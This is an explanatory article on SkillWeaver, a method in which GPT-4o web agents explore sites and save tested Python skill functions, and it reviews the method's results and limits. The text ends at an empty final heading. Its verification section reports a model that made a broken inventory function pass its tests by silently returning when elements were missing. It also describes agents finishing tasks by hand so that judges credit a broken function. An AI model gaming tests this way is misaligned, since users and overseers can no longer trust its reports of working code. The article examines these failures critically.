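# SkillWeaver: web agents that improve themselves by discovering skills

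## What is SkillWeaver, and what problem was it meant to solve?

SkillWeaver is a method for improving web agents, which are language models that operate a browser to carry out a task given in words, such as finding a restaurant or changing a price in an online shop. Before a user gives it a task, the agent explores a website. It sets itself small tasks, attempts them, turns the successful attempts into short Python functions, and tests and repairs those functions. When a user later gives it a task on the same site, the agent can call a function instead of working through the pages click by click.

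Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) reported in *SkillWeaver* that the functions raised the agent's success rate by 31.8% on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted imitations of common kinds of website, and by 39.8% on four live websites. Both figures are relative improvements, meaning the gain divided by the starting score. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

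A skill is a reusable procedure for a website, and SkillWeaver stores each one as a documented Python function. Zheng and colleagues call these functions APIs, which can mislead. An API is ordinarily an interface through which one program requests data or services from another, while theirs presses the buttons and fills in the boxes that a human visitor would use. The functions learned for one website make up its skill library, and the base agent is the same web agent before it has any of them. (*Compositional Skill Routing for LLM Agents* (2026) presents an unrelated system under the same name.)

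### Authors and publication status

The paper has eleven authors, from Ohio State University, the University of Virginia, Purdue University, Carnegie Mellon University and Cisco Research. Boyuan Zheng, Michael Fatemi and Xiaolong Jin contributed equally, Fatemi and Jin as interns in Ohio State's natural language processing group. Yu Su is listed last, which is customarily the senior author's place in this field. He co-directs the Ohio State group and has been an associate professor there since 2025, according to his profile on the reviewing site OpenReview. Zheng and Su had worked together on web agents before. Their joint papers, listed under *Boyuan Zheng 0001* in the dblp bibliography, include Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of web tasks, and a 2024 study of GPT-4V as a web agent.

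SkillWeaver was posted to the preprint server arXiv on 9 April 2025. Its project page, *SkillWeaver* (2025), listed it as "under review" at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM). ServiceNow's *Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), 2025* gives 7 July as the date of that year's final decisions, but there is no sign that the paper was accepted. The arXiv record for Zheng and colleagues has a single version and no conference reference, and dblp still listed the work only as a preprint in April 2026. The Ohio State group's own catalogue of agent papers also gives arXiv as SkillWeaver's publisher, although it lists COLM 2025 for a sister paper released the same day, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*. There is no record of whether the conference rejected SkillWeaver or the authors withdrew it.

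### How a web agent works

The base agent works in rounds. At the start of each round the model receives a screenshot of the page, the page's title and address, and an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the elements on the page. Browsers build such trees so that screen readers can describe a page to people who cannot see it. Each element gets one line, with its role (link, button, text box), its name in quotation marks and any further properties, and the indentation shows which element contains which. A much simplified page of restaurant reviews might come out like this:

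```
textbox "Search"
button "Search"
article "Seoul Garden"
    link "Share"
article "Hanok Kitchen"
    link "Share"
```

The outline leaves out most of the page's HTML and keeps the labels a person would rely on. However, according to *SkillWeaver*'s project page, some websites do not yield a natural tree, which may hurt the agent's performance there.

Next the model writes the body of a Python function that takes the page as its only input. The code controls the browser through a software library called Playwright and finds elements by their roles and names in the tree. To type a search term, for example, the model might write `await page.get_by_role("textbox", name="Search").fill("Korean")`. On the page above, "Share" alone would be ambiguous because two links have that name, so the prompt tells the model to select the enclosing article first, then the link inside it. An automatic check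 catches some common mistakes, such as selecting elements through the page's styling code instead of the tree, and returns an error message to the model.

Then the code runs in the browser. The next prompt contains the new state of the page and, for each earlier step, the model's reasoning, its code, and whatever the code returned, including error messages. The model finishes by writing a result instead of code, and Zheng and colleagues stop it after ten steps. Their prompt requires a click that leads to another page to be the last action of its step, because the model cannot predict what it will need to select on a page it has not seen. This rule slows the agent considerably.

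### Starting afresh on every task

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, write this kind of loop in two lines:

L(q, M, oᵢ) → aᵢ

T(sᵢ, aᵢ) → sᵢ₊₁

L is the language model, q is the user's instruction, M is a memory in the form of text, and oᵢ is what the agent observes at step i. The model uses q, M and oᵢ to produce an action aᵢ, and the environment's transition function T turns the site's current state, sᵢ, into the next one. At first, M holds only the documentation of built-in actions such as clicking and typing. If nothing is added to M and L stays the same, the agent carries nothing over from one task on a website to the next.

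People do better than this. Zheng and colleagues give the example of someone new to Yelp, who at first has to explore the site to learn what it offers. After some practice, she can find an expensive Korean restaurant with a routine of three actions: type "Korean" in the search bar, click the magnifier, and click "$$$$" on the results page. She can also build on the routine, since reserving a table starts with finding the restaurant.

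The base agent has to locate the search bar in the tree every time. Because the search loads a new page, those three actions take at least two rounds, each with a call to the model and a chance of a mistake. A stored function can run all three in one go because the agent writes it after seeing both pages.

How much an agent gains by keeping something from past tasks depends on how repetitive its work is. WebArena is repetitive by design, with many tasks generated from shared templates, so a solution to one task nearly solves the next. Wang and colleagues tested how much this inflated the results of their own memory method. Over the whole benchmark, their agent with memory completed 35.5% of tasks, against 15.0% for a comparable agent that also saw pages only as accessibility trees. On a subset with one task per template, the scores were 33.2% and 20.5%. The lead shrank from 20.5 percentage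 points to 12.7, which suggests that a good part of it came from near-duplicates, though most of the lead remained. The agent with memory also needed fewer steps per task over the full benchmark, averaging 5.9 against 7.9. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) reports more generally that, on WebArena, agents that keep a record of past interactions do much better than those that keep none.

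### Earlier ways of learning from experience

The idea that web agents should learn from their own history already existed in April 2025, but Zheng and colleagues disputed the form in which earlier systems stored that history.

Many of those systems kept trajectories, which are full records of every page the agent observed and every action it took in one attempt. The simplest way to use a trajectory is to put it in the prompt as a worked example for a similar task, as Shikhar Murty and colleagues did in BAGEL (2024). The objection is that a trajectory records one case and leaves the general procedure implicit. For example, a model that sees somebody search for Korean food must work out which parts would change for Thai. Zheng and colleagues add that trajectories are bulky, which makes them hard to pass between agents. In Mind2Web, the screenshots and HTML files for a single trajectory take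 up about 0.3 gigabytes, for an average of 7.3 actions. However, that figure is for raw recordings, and a trajectory reduced to text for a prompt would be far smaller, so the lack of abstraction is the more serious objection.

Trajectories can also be used to fine-tune a model, which means training it further, so that it is more likely to repeat the successful actions. Zheng and colleagues object that this requires heavy training, that the resulting agents tend to overfit the sites and tasks in the data, and that repeated updates risk catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses older abilities as it trains on new material. A website may also change its layout after training ends.

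The criticism of poor generalization fits some of these systems less well than others. In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, first posted in December 2024, Zhou, Yang and colleagues had a model propose tasks from information about a website, an agent attempt them, and a second model judge the attempts from what was visible on screen. SkillWeaver practices in a similar way. PAE then used the judgments as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's model directly. The trained agent improved by around 50% in relative terms on tasks and websites that were not in its training.

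Agent Workflow Memory is the closest to SkillWeaver in purpose. SkillWeaver criticizes it, though Zora Zhiruo Wang and Graham Neubig are authors of both papers. The method extracts recurring routines, called workflows, from past attempts and adds them to the agent's memory. Each workflow has a plain-language title, such as finding a place by its name, and a series of steps. Each step describes the state of the page in a sentence, then gives the reasoning for the next action and the action itself. The prompt specifies general routines, so "dry cat food" in the original task becomes a placeholder for any product name. Workflows can also build on each other. In one run on WebArena's map site, the agent used its routine for finding a place as the start of a longer one for looking up the place's zip code.

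Zheng and colleagues raise two objections to this. The first is that routines in natural language are hard to verify formally and hard to combine with precision. The individual actions in a workflow are executable, but the workflow as a whole is advice: the model reads it and still has to produce every click, so there is no single object that one could run to see whether it works. The second objection concerns where the experience comes from. Agent Workflow Memory learned either from the test tasks as they arrived or from good examples prepared beforehand, whereas SkillWeaver explores a site with no tasks from outside. Wang draws the same line between the two papers of April 2025, describing the sister paper as online adaptation and SkillWeaver as offline exploration. (The contrast is a little too sharp as regards Agent Workflow Memory, which could in principle also take examples that a model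 had synthesized.)

The paper does not test the first objection. Its WebArena results do not include Agent Workflow Memory, which scored 35.5%, higher than the 29.8% that SkillWeaver's agent reached with its skills. The scores are not directly comparable because the systems used different models and agent software, and one of them learned from the test tasks. The sister paper provides better evidence for code over prose. In it, Wang and colleagues found that agents using program skills had a higher success rate on WebArena and took fewer steps than agents using text skills. In *WebXSkill*, Wang, Wu and colleagues later described a drawback of code. They argue that text skills cannot be executed, but code skills are opaque to the agent that calls them, so when a function fails halfway, the agent lacks the step-by-step understanding it needs to recover.

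### Voyager, and learning outside the weights

The idea of a growing library of code came from *Voyager* (2023), in which Guanzhi Wang, Yuqi Xie and colleagues introduced an agent for the video game Minecraft that explored without human intervention and saved what it learned as executable programs. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up that studies the use of images, describes Voyager as three cooperating parts. One chooses the next task based on the agent's surroundings and inventory, another writes JavaScript code to carry it out, and a critic checks the outcome and sends failed attempts back with feedback. Successful programs go into the library, where later programs can call them.

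SkillWeaver applies this scheme to websites, which differ from Minecraft in two ways. Voyager's programs controlled the game through Mineflayer, a programming interface for Minecraft bots, while SkillWeaver's functions have to work through the visible page, including its pop-ups and ambiguous buttons. Voyager could also use its library to solve new tasks in a freshly generated Minecraft world, because every world has the same rules. Websites have no such common rules, so a function that filters restaurants on Yelp is of no use on a car sales site. SkillWeaver therefore explores each website separately and builds a library for it.

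Voyager and SkillWeaver are both what Zheng and colleagues call non-parametric methods, which store experience without changing the language model's parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning store experience by changing these numbers, which in the notation above means changing L. Agent Workflow Memory leaves L unchanged and adds text to M. SkillWeaver also leaves L unchanged, but its functions add to the actions the agent can take, so besides clicking and typing, it can run a whole search as one action. The "self-improvement" in the paper's title is therefore the growth of a library of functions, and GPT-4o itself stays the same however long the exploration lasts.

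Keeping the learning outside the weights has practical advantages. A person can read, correct or delete a function, or give it to a different model, which lets skills transfer between agents. The approach also works with models that researchers can reach only through a company's servers, such as GPT-4o. But the library helps only on sites the agent has explored, and only if the model picks the right function at the right moment. An agent whose weights are updated through practice, like that of Zhou and colleagues, can apply some of what it learned to sites it has never visited.

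*SkillSmith* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly pursued the two kinds of learning separately, and proposes combining them. The agent in *WebChallenger* (2026) also explores websites before it receives any task, but it stores something closer to a map than a code library. It divides each page into sections, keeps a short summary of each, and later opens only the sections that the task requires.

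## How does the agent discover, write and test a skill?

SkillWeaver uses GPT-4o to explore each website for 160 iterations. Each iteration is either an attempt at a new skill or a test of an existing one, so more tests mean fewer new attempts. An iteration allows up to ten steps, so the agent can take up to 1,600 steps on a site. Proposing tasks, judging attempts and writing code require separate model calls.

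The paper includes the prompts for each stage, and Zheng and colleagues have released their code. An independent review, written for a project called Commonplace, covers one version of the code and allows some comparison with the paper.

### Proposing a task

The model sees the page in the same form as the base agent, along with a list of the skills it has already proposed, and is asked to propose a new one. Zheng and colleagues want three kinds of task. Procedural tasks are short workflows, such as identifying a pill on Drugs.com by its imprint and color. Navigational tasks lead to a part of the site, such as the customer reviews in a shop's management pages. Information-seeking tasks collect everything of one kind, such as all the commits (saved changes) in a software project.

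The model lists several candidates and rates the usefulness of each from 1 to 5, where 5 means difficult and frequently needed. It then writes out the steps for each, counts the clicks and typing actions, adds that count to the rating, and chooses the candidate with the highest total. The prompt rules out single clicks and favors skills that create, change or filter data.

This formula can rank a long, rarely useful task above a short, useful one, because the usefulness rating stops at 5 while the number of actions has no limit. An everyday search that takes three actions and earns a 5 for usefulness scores 8, but an obscure form that takes seven actions and earns a 2 scores 9. That fits poorly with the stated aim of short, reusable skills. Zheng and colleagues also describe a curriculum that moves from simple skills to complex ones, yet the printed prompt has no instruction to start with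 easy tasks. Any such progression has to come from the growing library, whose functions later attempts can use, and from the ten-step limit, which filters out tasks too long for the agent to finish.

### Practice and the reward model

For a procedural or navigational task, the base agent works through the site as it would for a user. For an information-seeking task, the model writes code to extract the data from the page's HTML, then, in response to a second prompt, compares the result with the HTML and suggests corrections. On long pages, the model receives only the beginning of the HTML, so a list that stops too early can look complete.

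The reward model, a language model with a short prompt, then judges whether the attempt succeeded. It receives the task, a log of the agent's actions and a screenshot of the final page, and returns its reasoning and a verdict of true or false. (The main text of the paper mentions screenshots for the whole sequence of actions, but the printed prompt and the released code use only the last one.) The verdict is used to decide whether the attempt can become a function, not to train a model.

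Such verdicts are often wrong. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 attempts by web agents and compared the labels with the verdicts of twelve language-model judges. The judge most like SkillWeaver's was GPT-4o with the final screenshot. Its precision on WebArena was 69.9%, meaning that about three in ten of the attempts it approved had failed.

Precision is probably higher for SkillWeaver, because precision rises with the agent's success rate. Suppose a judge approves 80% of successful attempts and 18% of failed ones. If a third of all attempts succeed, the judge's precision is 69%, but if two thirds succeed, it is 90%. SkillWeaver's agent practices short tasks, many of which it should be able to do, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure their reward model's precision during exploration.

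A stronger judge would help only up to a point. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, examined related methods whose judges see the agent's own text and, in some setups, the final state of the browser. Such a judge cannot tell whether the agent found a piece of information on a page or made it up, and neither can a more capable model given the same input. Showing the judge every page would fix this, but could use more tokens than the attempt itself.

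More recent judges also make mistakes, but mostly by rejecting successful attempts. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used 292 of the expert-labeled attempts to test several judges that saw text but no screenshots. Of the attempts that the generative language models among them approved, 77–89% were successful, but these models recognized only 35–65% of the successful attempts. This trade-off is reasonable for building a library, because wrongly rejecting an attempt wastes an iteration, while wrongly approving one can leave a faulty function in the library for every later task. The same judges were poor at noticing side effects, such as an unwanted purchase, and SkillWeaver's prompt does not include a check for side effects.

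### Writing the function

After a successful attempt, the model receives the recorded pages and actions as text and writes a Python function for the general case. In the pill example, the practice run used the imprint "93 5510", the color white and an oval shape. The resulting function, `identify_pill`, takes any imprint, with color and shape as optional parameters. The function begins with a docstring, a plain-language description of what it does and what state the site must be in. The docstring includes a usage log, where the model records earlier uses and their results.

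The prompt contains many rules to make functions reusable. Each function should begin by opening a fixed address, so that it works wherever the agent is on the site. Parameters should be names a person would recognize, such as a product's name rather than its internal number. If a button is labeled "See reviews (194)", the function has to match the label with any number, because the count will change.

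According to the Commonplace review, the released program enforces some of these rules with static checks, which inspect the code without running it. It rejects functions with no docstring or opening address, parameters that end in `_id`, code that catches every possible error, and selectors based on the page's styling code. The model gets up to ten retries to fix violations. Some functions printed in the paper would apparently fail these checks. `identify_pill` finds its search button through a styling class, and a function for searching Cookpad by cuisine never opens an address. Either the checks changed or Zheng and colleagues did not apply them to every function.

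The rule about selectors affects how long a skill keeps working. Playwright's *Locators* documentation recommends finding elements by role because selectors tied to a page's structure can break when the structure changes. It also explains that the browser library looks up an element again each time the code acts on it. Hajimiri and colleagues found that the functions in the sister paper's method often refer to elements by temporary identifiers instead, which may point to something else after a page reloads. A function that looks for a button called "Search" still works after a reload, but it will fail if the site renames the button.

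### Testing and repair

Honing begins with running the function. If the function needs only the page as input, the program can run it directly. Otherwise, the model invents parameter values as a test case. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the process with `delete_merged_branches`, a function for GitLab, where programmers develop software together. Programmers often work on separate copies of a project, called branches, which they can delete after merging the changes into the main version. The function takes a project's path, opens its list of branches, clicks "Delete merged branches", and types "delete" into a confirmation dialog.

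In the test, the agent called the function for a project named `accessible-html-content-patterns`. The function opened the list and the dialog, then stopped with an error because its code referred to a single text box and the page had two, GitLab's search box and the one in the dialog. Playwright raises an exception when an action could apply to more than one element. This was useful because a more lenient library might have typed "delete" into the search box and continued.

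The agent's next prompt contained the exception, and the dialog was still open. The agent completed the task with ordinary actions, selecting the dialog first and then the text box inside it. The model then made the same change to the stored function. In simplified form:

```
# before
await page.get_by_role("textbox").fill("delete")

# after
dialog = page.get_by_role("dialog", name="Delete all merged branches?")
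await dialog.get_by_role("textbox").fill("delete")
```

The printed record does not show a run of the repaired function. In the released code, a test that raises an exception does not count as a pass, and replacing a function resets its number of passed tests to zero, so the new version would need its own run without an exception. But the agent had already deleted the merged branches, so unless somebody reset the site, another test on the same project would press the right buttons but delete nothing.

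The usage log also doesn't show whether a success came from running the skill's code or from the agent's original practice run. It records an earlier success on a different project, but the faulty selector would probably have failed there too, since GitLab's search box was not specific to this project. The entry most likely describes the practice run, which the agent did step by step.

Refusing to count a run with an exception closes one loophole. Otherwise, an agent could call a broken function and finish the task by hand, and a judge looking at the outcome would credit the function. In the sister paper, Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the agent solve the original task again with the new skill and cutting off ordinary actions after the last call to it, but this did not work reliably. When Hajimiri and colleagues ran that method with GPT-5.4-mini on WebArena's shopping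 site, the function failed immediately in 72.2% of verification runs. In 54.2% of those cases the run still passed, which added a potentially broken function to the library.

### Skills that call other skills

While practicing, the agent can use functions from earlier iterations, so some new functions call old ones. Zheng and colleagues refer to these new functions as compositional APIs and say they began to appear after a certain number of iterations. Their example is `apply_multiple_filters`, for the car sales site Cars.com. It opens the search page, then calls `close_overlays` to remove anything covering the page, `filter_cars_by_make_and_model` to choose the car, and `refine_search_by_distance_and_zip` to limit the area. Its own code sets a maximum price and presses the search button.

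This lets a later agent run a search with five criteria as a single action. A repair to `close_overlays`, or an error in it, would also affect every function that calls it. If the composite function cannot find the price menu, it prints a message and continues, so the search can return cars above the buyer's limit without raising an exception. The paper does not report how many of the learned functions were composite or whether they were more useful than simple ones.

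### Choosing skills for a later task

When a user gives the agent a task, a separate model call selects functions from the library. The model is instructed to break the task into steps, consider each function, and return the names of those that might help. Zheng and colleagues write that this module also removes functions whose preconditions the page does not meet, although the printed prompt mentions only usefulness. The released code selects functions once, before the agent's first step, so the agent will not see a function whose relevance becomes clear only on a later page. In evaluations, the code by default also hides functions that have not passed a test.

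The agent's prompt then includes the name, parameters and docstring of each selected function, but not its code. The agent therefore has to rely on the docstring, which a model wrote and may be wrong. The prompt also requires the agent to use a function if one exists for the action it wants to take.

For instance, Zheng and colleagues list `apply_discount_code` among their correctly implemented skills. According to its docstring, the skill handles invalid codes by looking for error messages or a missing discount. The code only opens the checkout page, enters the discount code and clicks "Apply Discount". The usage log has a single entry, an attempt with an invalid code. An agent that relied on the docstring would wrongly expect the skill to check whether the discount code worked.

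### What it takes to be verified

Zheng and colleagues counted a function as verified if calling it raised no exception. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes SkillWeaver's tests as useful evidence, but weaker than a full check that the function does what it is meant to do, since a pass may show only that the function doesn't fail immediately. The SkillWeaver paper's appendix contains a clear example.

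`update_product_quantity` is meant to change the stock of a product in Magento, the software behind WebArena's online shop. It should open the product's page, go to the advanced inventory settings, enter the new quantity and save. In testing, the agent used the function incorrectly, and it could not find the buttons and boxes it needed. The model could have changed the function's parameters or added a check that the function was on the right page. Instead, it put each action inside a condition, as in this simplified excerpt:

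```
if await box.count() > 0:
    await box.fill(str(new_quantity))
else:
    print("Quantity input not found.")
    return
```

If the box is missing, the function prints a message and returns. The stock stays the same, but the function passes because it raises no exception. The prompt for writing skills does tell the model to recover from errors or raise them again instead of just printing them, and the released code rejects broad error-catching blocks. Neither safeguard catches this function, because it looks for the box before using it, so no error occurs. The printed message does appear in the agent's next prompt, so an attentive agent could still notice the failure in a later task. The paper says that such false passes happened occasionally but gives no count, so the share of verified functions that worked is unknown.

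The released code seems somewhat stricter than the criterion in the paper. According to the Commonplace review, it credits a function only if the reward model judges the test successful and no exception occurred. This should catch a silent failure that is visible on the final page. But if the function does nothing and the agent then changes the quantity itself, the check can miss the failure, because the final page looks right and the log contains no exception.

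A function can also fail its tests even if it is correct. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that tried to learn how to add a collaborator to a GitLab project. An invented product name is enough to test a search box, but this form needs the email address of a real user, and the agent had no list of addresses to try. It could not verify the skill, however well the function filled in the form, and the evaluation setting in the released code would hide such a function from later agents. Zheng and colleagues suggest generating suitable test cases automatically, which on a live website would require real accounts or data that the agent is allowed to use.

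Later systems check more closely what a function accomplishes. *SkillCraft* (2026) describes a verifier that rejects a skill if, for example, more than half of the fields in its output are "Unknown", "None" or zero. That suits functions that return data, but `update_product_quantity` returns nothing even when it works. *ContractSkill* (2026) has a better check for functions that change a page. It pairs each step of a skill with a statement of what should be true afterwards, and an ordinary program compares that statement with the page's address, text or form values. SkillWeaver prompts the model not to write functions that verify whether an earlier skill succeeded. A check that the quantity box contained the requested number would have exposed `update_product_quantity` in its first test, because there was no box to read.

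## How much did the skills help, and did they transfer to other agents?

Zheng and colleagues tested the skills on WebArena and on four live websites. WebArena imitates an online shop, a shop's management pages (a content management system, or CMS), a Reddit-style forum, GitLab and a map. Its pages stay the same between runs, and a program marks each task as a success or a failure. The site counts in the paper's appendix add up to 764 tasks instead of the full 812, and the reported averages fit a total of 764. The other 48 are probably tasks that span several sites, which the sister paper lists separately.

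The live test used tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 real websites. Because exploring a site is expensive, Zheng and colleagues kept only four sites that Playwright could access and that had at least eight tasks each. That left 57 tasks, from opening a page about ibuprofen interactions to finding the cheapest used eight-cylinder BMW within limits on year, price and mileage. The researchers judged the attempts by hand.

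The table gives success rates in percent. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model than GPT-4o, took part only in the WebArena test.

| Website | Tasks | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with skills | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 17.8 | 22.2 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| Map | 109 | 27.5 | 33.9 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| Shop | 187 | 19.8 | 27.2 | 11.8 | 17.1 |
| Shop management (CMS) | 182 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
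| Forum | 106 | 37.7 | 50.0 | 18.9 | 26.4 |
| **WebArena overall** | 764 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Drugs.com | 23 | 65.0 | 87.0 | – | – |
| Flight booking | 17 | 11.7 | 29.4 | – | – |
| Cookpad | 8 | 62.5 | 75.0 | – | – |
| Cars.com | 9 | 11.1 | 11.1 | – | – |
| **Live sites overall** | 57 | 40.2 | 56.2 | – | – |

### How certain are the gains?

On WebArena, GPT-4o completed about 173 tasks without skills and 228 with them, and it improved on all five sites. The gain was 7.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 12 points if each task counts as an independent trial. Many tasks share a template, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger, but the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

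The result on live websites is much less certain. The agent completed about 23 of the 57 tasks without skills and 32 with them. Five of the nine extra successes came from Drugs.com, three from the flight site and one from Cookpad. On Cars.com, the skills got the agent to the right final page in four of the nine tasks, but it then failed at steps that required a close understanding of what was on screen.

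With so few tasks, the 95% interval is roughly 29–53% for the score without skills and 43–68% for the score with them. Treated as separate samples, the two scores are compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 34. A paired comparison would be more informative, since both versions of the agent attempted the same tasks, but the paper gives only totals, not the number of tasks the agent could do only without skills. If the skills fixed nine tasks and broke none, chance would produce such a lopsided result about once in 250 times, but if they fixed fifteen and broke six, about once in 13.

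The paper also gives inconsistent percentages for the WebArena gains. The abstract gives GPT-4o's relative improvement as 31.8%, but the results section gives 39.8%, which is the figure for the live sites. The abstract is correct, because GPT-4o gained 55 successes on a base of 173. For GPT-4o-mini, the text gives 54.3% and the results table 45%. Successes rose from about 70 to about 108, so 54.3% is correct, and the 45% may be 54% with its digits swapped. The abstract's "up to 54.3%" is misleading, because 54.3% is the average gain. The largest gain on a single site was 133%, on the CMS, where GPT-4o-mini went from 6 successes to 14 out of 182 tasks.

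### Transfer from GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini

To test skill transfer, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the functions that GPT-4o had learned and left the rest of the agent's design unchanged. GPT-4o-mini's score rose by 4.9 points, which was 2.3 points less than GPT-4o's gain. It was a larger relative gain, though, because GPT-4o-mini started from a much lower score. Chance could easily produce a 2.3-point difference, so the experiment doesn't establish which model benefited more.

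It does show that a weaker model can use a stronger one's functions. However, GPT-4o explored the sites and wrote and repaired the functions. GPT-4o-mini received the finished library, so it did not improve itself. Zheng and colleagues did not have GPT-4o-mini explore the sites, so it is unknown whether it could have built a useful library.

The transferred skills also closed only a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o without skills. Zheng and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini with skills beat the original WebArena agent, which they list as running on GPT-4o and scoring 12.3%. But their own base agent scored 22.6% with GPT-4o, so much of that lead comes from better agent software.

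Later work tested the ability to write skills separately from the ability to use them. In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes write skills for tasks such as editing spreadsheets and searching long documents, then exchanged the skills between models. None of the tasks involved navigating websites. On simulated household tasks, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 63.4% with its own skills and 70.2% with those of a 27-billion-parameter model. A 4-billion-parameter model often failed to follow the document-search procedures it wrote, and these skills slightly lowered its own score but raised the largest model's from 42.1% to 52.9%.

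Transfer can also lower performance. The same small model's spreadsheet skills cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. The skills included workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, such as writing code one line at a time, which kept the stronger model from writing a complete script. They also added checks that used up the stronger model's limited steps.

### Do stronger models gain more?

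Tang and colleagues found that larger Qwen models gained more from skills. The average gains were 12.3, 17.5 and 23.9 points for the models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the relative gains also rose with size. Each model used skills it had developed itself, so these figures reflect both how well it wrote skills and how well it used them. But the larger models still gained more when all three used the same spreadsheet skills, written by the largest model.

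Two other studies, however, found that skills helped smaller models more. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports larger relative effects for smaller models within the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), one spreadsheet skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 1.8 points and a smaller Qwen model's by 9.5. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no reliable benefit for compact models, larger models or models set to reason at length.

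These results are compatible if the gain from a skill depends on both how much room a model has to improve and how well it can carry out the skill. A strong model would then gain little because it doesn't need the advice, and a weak model could also gain little if it cannot follow the procedure. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, counts SkillWeaver among the evidence that weaker models have larger relative gains, but treats this pattern as a hypothesis because the studies differ in their agent software and in how they define a gain.

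### Comparison with other methods and human-written APIs

Zheng and colleagues compared their WebArena scores with those of two earlier systems. One of them, AutoEval, uses a language model's judgments to guide further attempts while the agent works on a task. It scored 26.9% overall, below SkillWeaver's 29.8%, but did much better on the shop (39.6% against 27.2%) and slightly better on GitLab. Zheng and colleagues attribute the shop result to tasks that need a lot of interaction to find information such as product details. SkillWeaver's largest lead was on the forum, where it scored 50.0% against AutoEval's 20.8%. SkillWeaver's base agent scored 37.7% there without skills, so more than half of that lead came from the base agent.

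SteP, which gives the agent human-written workflows for particular sites, scored 33.0%, higher than SkillWeaver. SkillWeaver scored a few points higher on the map and the CMS, but about ten points lower on GitLab, the shop and the forum. Its advantage over SteP is that it doesn't need people to write workflows.

Zheng and colleagues also compared SkillWeaver's functions with human-written APIs, which they took from official documentation and other sources. On the forum and the shop, where the human-written APIs had low and medium coverage respectively, agents did about as well with SkillWeaver's functions. On GitLab and the map, where coverage was high, agents did better with the human-written APIs. Learned functions therefore seem most useful for sites that offer programs little direct access. They are a poor substitute for a good official API, which can return data without searching or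 clicking through pages.

### Unused skills and wrong parameters

A correct function helps only if the agent calls it, and calls it properly. Zheng and colleagues illustrate both kinds of failure with Cookpad, a recipe site. Asked to save a hamburger recipe, the agent ignored `search_recipes_by_cuisine_type`, which would have found one. The oversight is understandable because the name suggests that the function searches only by cuisine, but it types its parameter into the site's general search box. Another function in the library, `search_recipes_by_ingredients`, has the same code and a name that also makes it seem narrower than it is.

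In the other case, the agent had to find gluten-free chocolate chip cookies without nuts. It chose the ingredient search but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts", and Cookpad does not treat a minus sign as an exclusion. Zheng and colleagues say "chocolate chip without nuts" would have been correct. (The faulty search found nothing according to the paper, but returned recipes with nuts according to their project page.) The docstring gave examples of ingredient lists but did not explain how to exclude an ingredient.

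Later systems try to offer the agent fewer, more relevant skills. WebXSkill links each skill to the kind of page where it applies and checks that the necessary buttons and boxes are present. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on a 154-task subset of WebArena. The agent completed 69.5% of the tasks, compared with 59.1% when it searched the same skills as one flat list. *Online Skill Learning for Web Agents via State-Grounded Dynamic Retrieval* describes an agent that looks for suitable skills at every step instead of once at the start. With GPT-4.1, that agent scored 37.5% on WebArena, a relative gain of 10.6% over the best method it was compared with.

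### What the paper did not measure

Zheng and colleagues report results only for the complete method, so we don't know how much each stage contributed. They did not compare the final library with one built without honing.

Two later experiments suggest that testing skills matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues removed verification from WebXSkill, its score fell from 69.5% to 55.2%, below the 59.7% that GPT-5 reached with no skills. In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues tried versions of Agent Skill Induction, the sister paper's method, on WebArena's shopping site. They obtained 32.6% with untested text skills, 39.0% with tested skills rewritten as text, and 40.1% with tested functions that the agent could call. Most of the gain came with the tested skills, even when the agent only read them as text. The 1.1-point difference between the two tested versions is about two tasks.

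Over the whole benchmark, Agent Skill Induction raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.7% to 40.4%. This 7.7-point gain is close to SkillWeaver's 7.2, although Agent Skill Induction had the advantage of learning from the test tasks.

The SkillWeaver paper also has no learning curve, so it does not show whether 160 iterations per site were too few or more than necessary. In *SCAFFOLD*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran SkillWeaver with GPT-4o writing the functions and a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using them. The score leveled off around the second of five rounds and ended at 29.1%. Its closeness to the original 29.8% is a coincidence, because the model, step limit and training procedure were all different. *SCAFFOLD* also wrongly states that SkillWeaver's functions cannot call one another, so its rerun may not match the original closely. The paper's own system, which merges duplicate skills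 and periodically retrains the model on its successes, reached 42.7% and was still improving in the fifth round. Without the retraining it scored 34.7%, which suggests that a skill library alone has limits.

In He and colleagues' rerun, SkillWeaver's agent needed 9.6 calls to its main model per successful task, compared with 18.7 for a simple agent without skills. However, exploring a site to learn the skills also takes calls. If these savings applied to the original system, the agent would need to complete about 175 tasks successfully on the same site to make up for an exploration that used all 1,600 of its permitted steps. This is a rough estimate that leaves out the calls for proposing tasks, judging attempts and writing code. Even so, exploration makes more sense for a site that an agent will use constantly than for one it will visit a few times.

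### Retests with newer models

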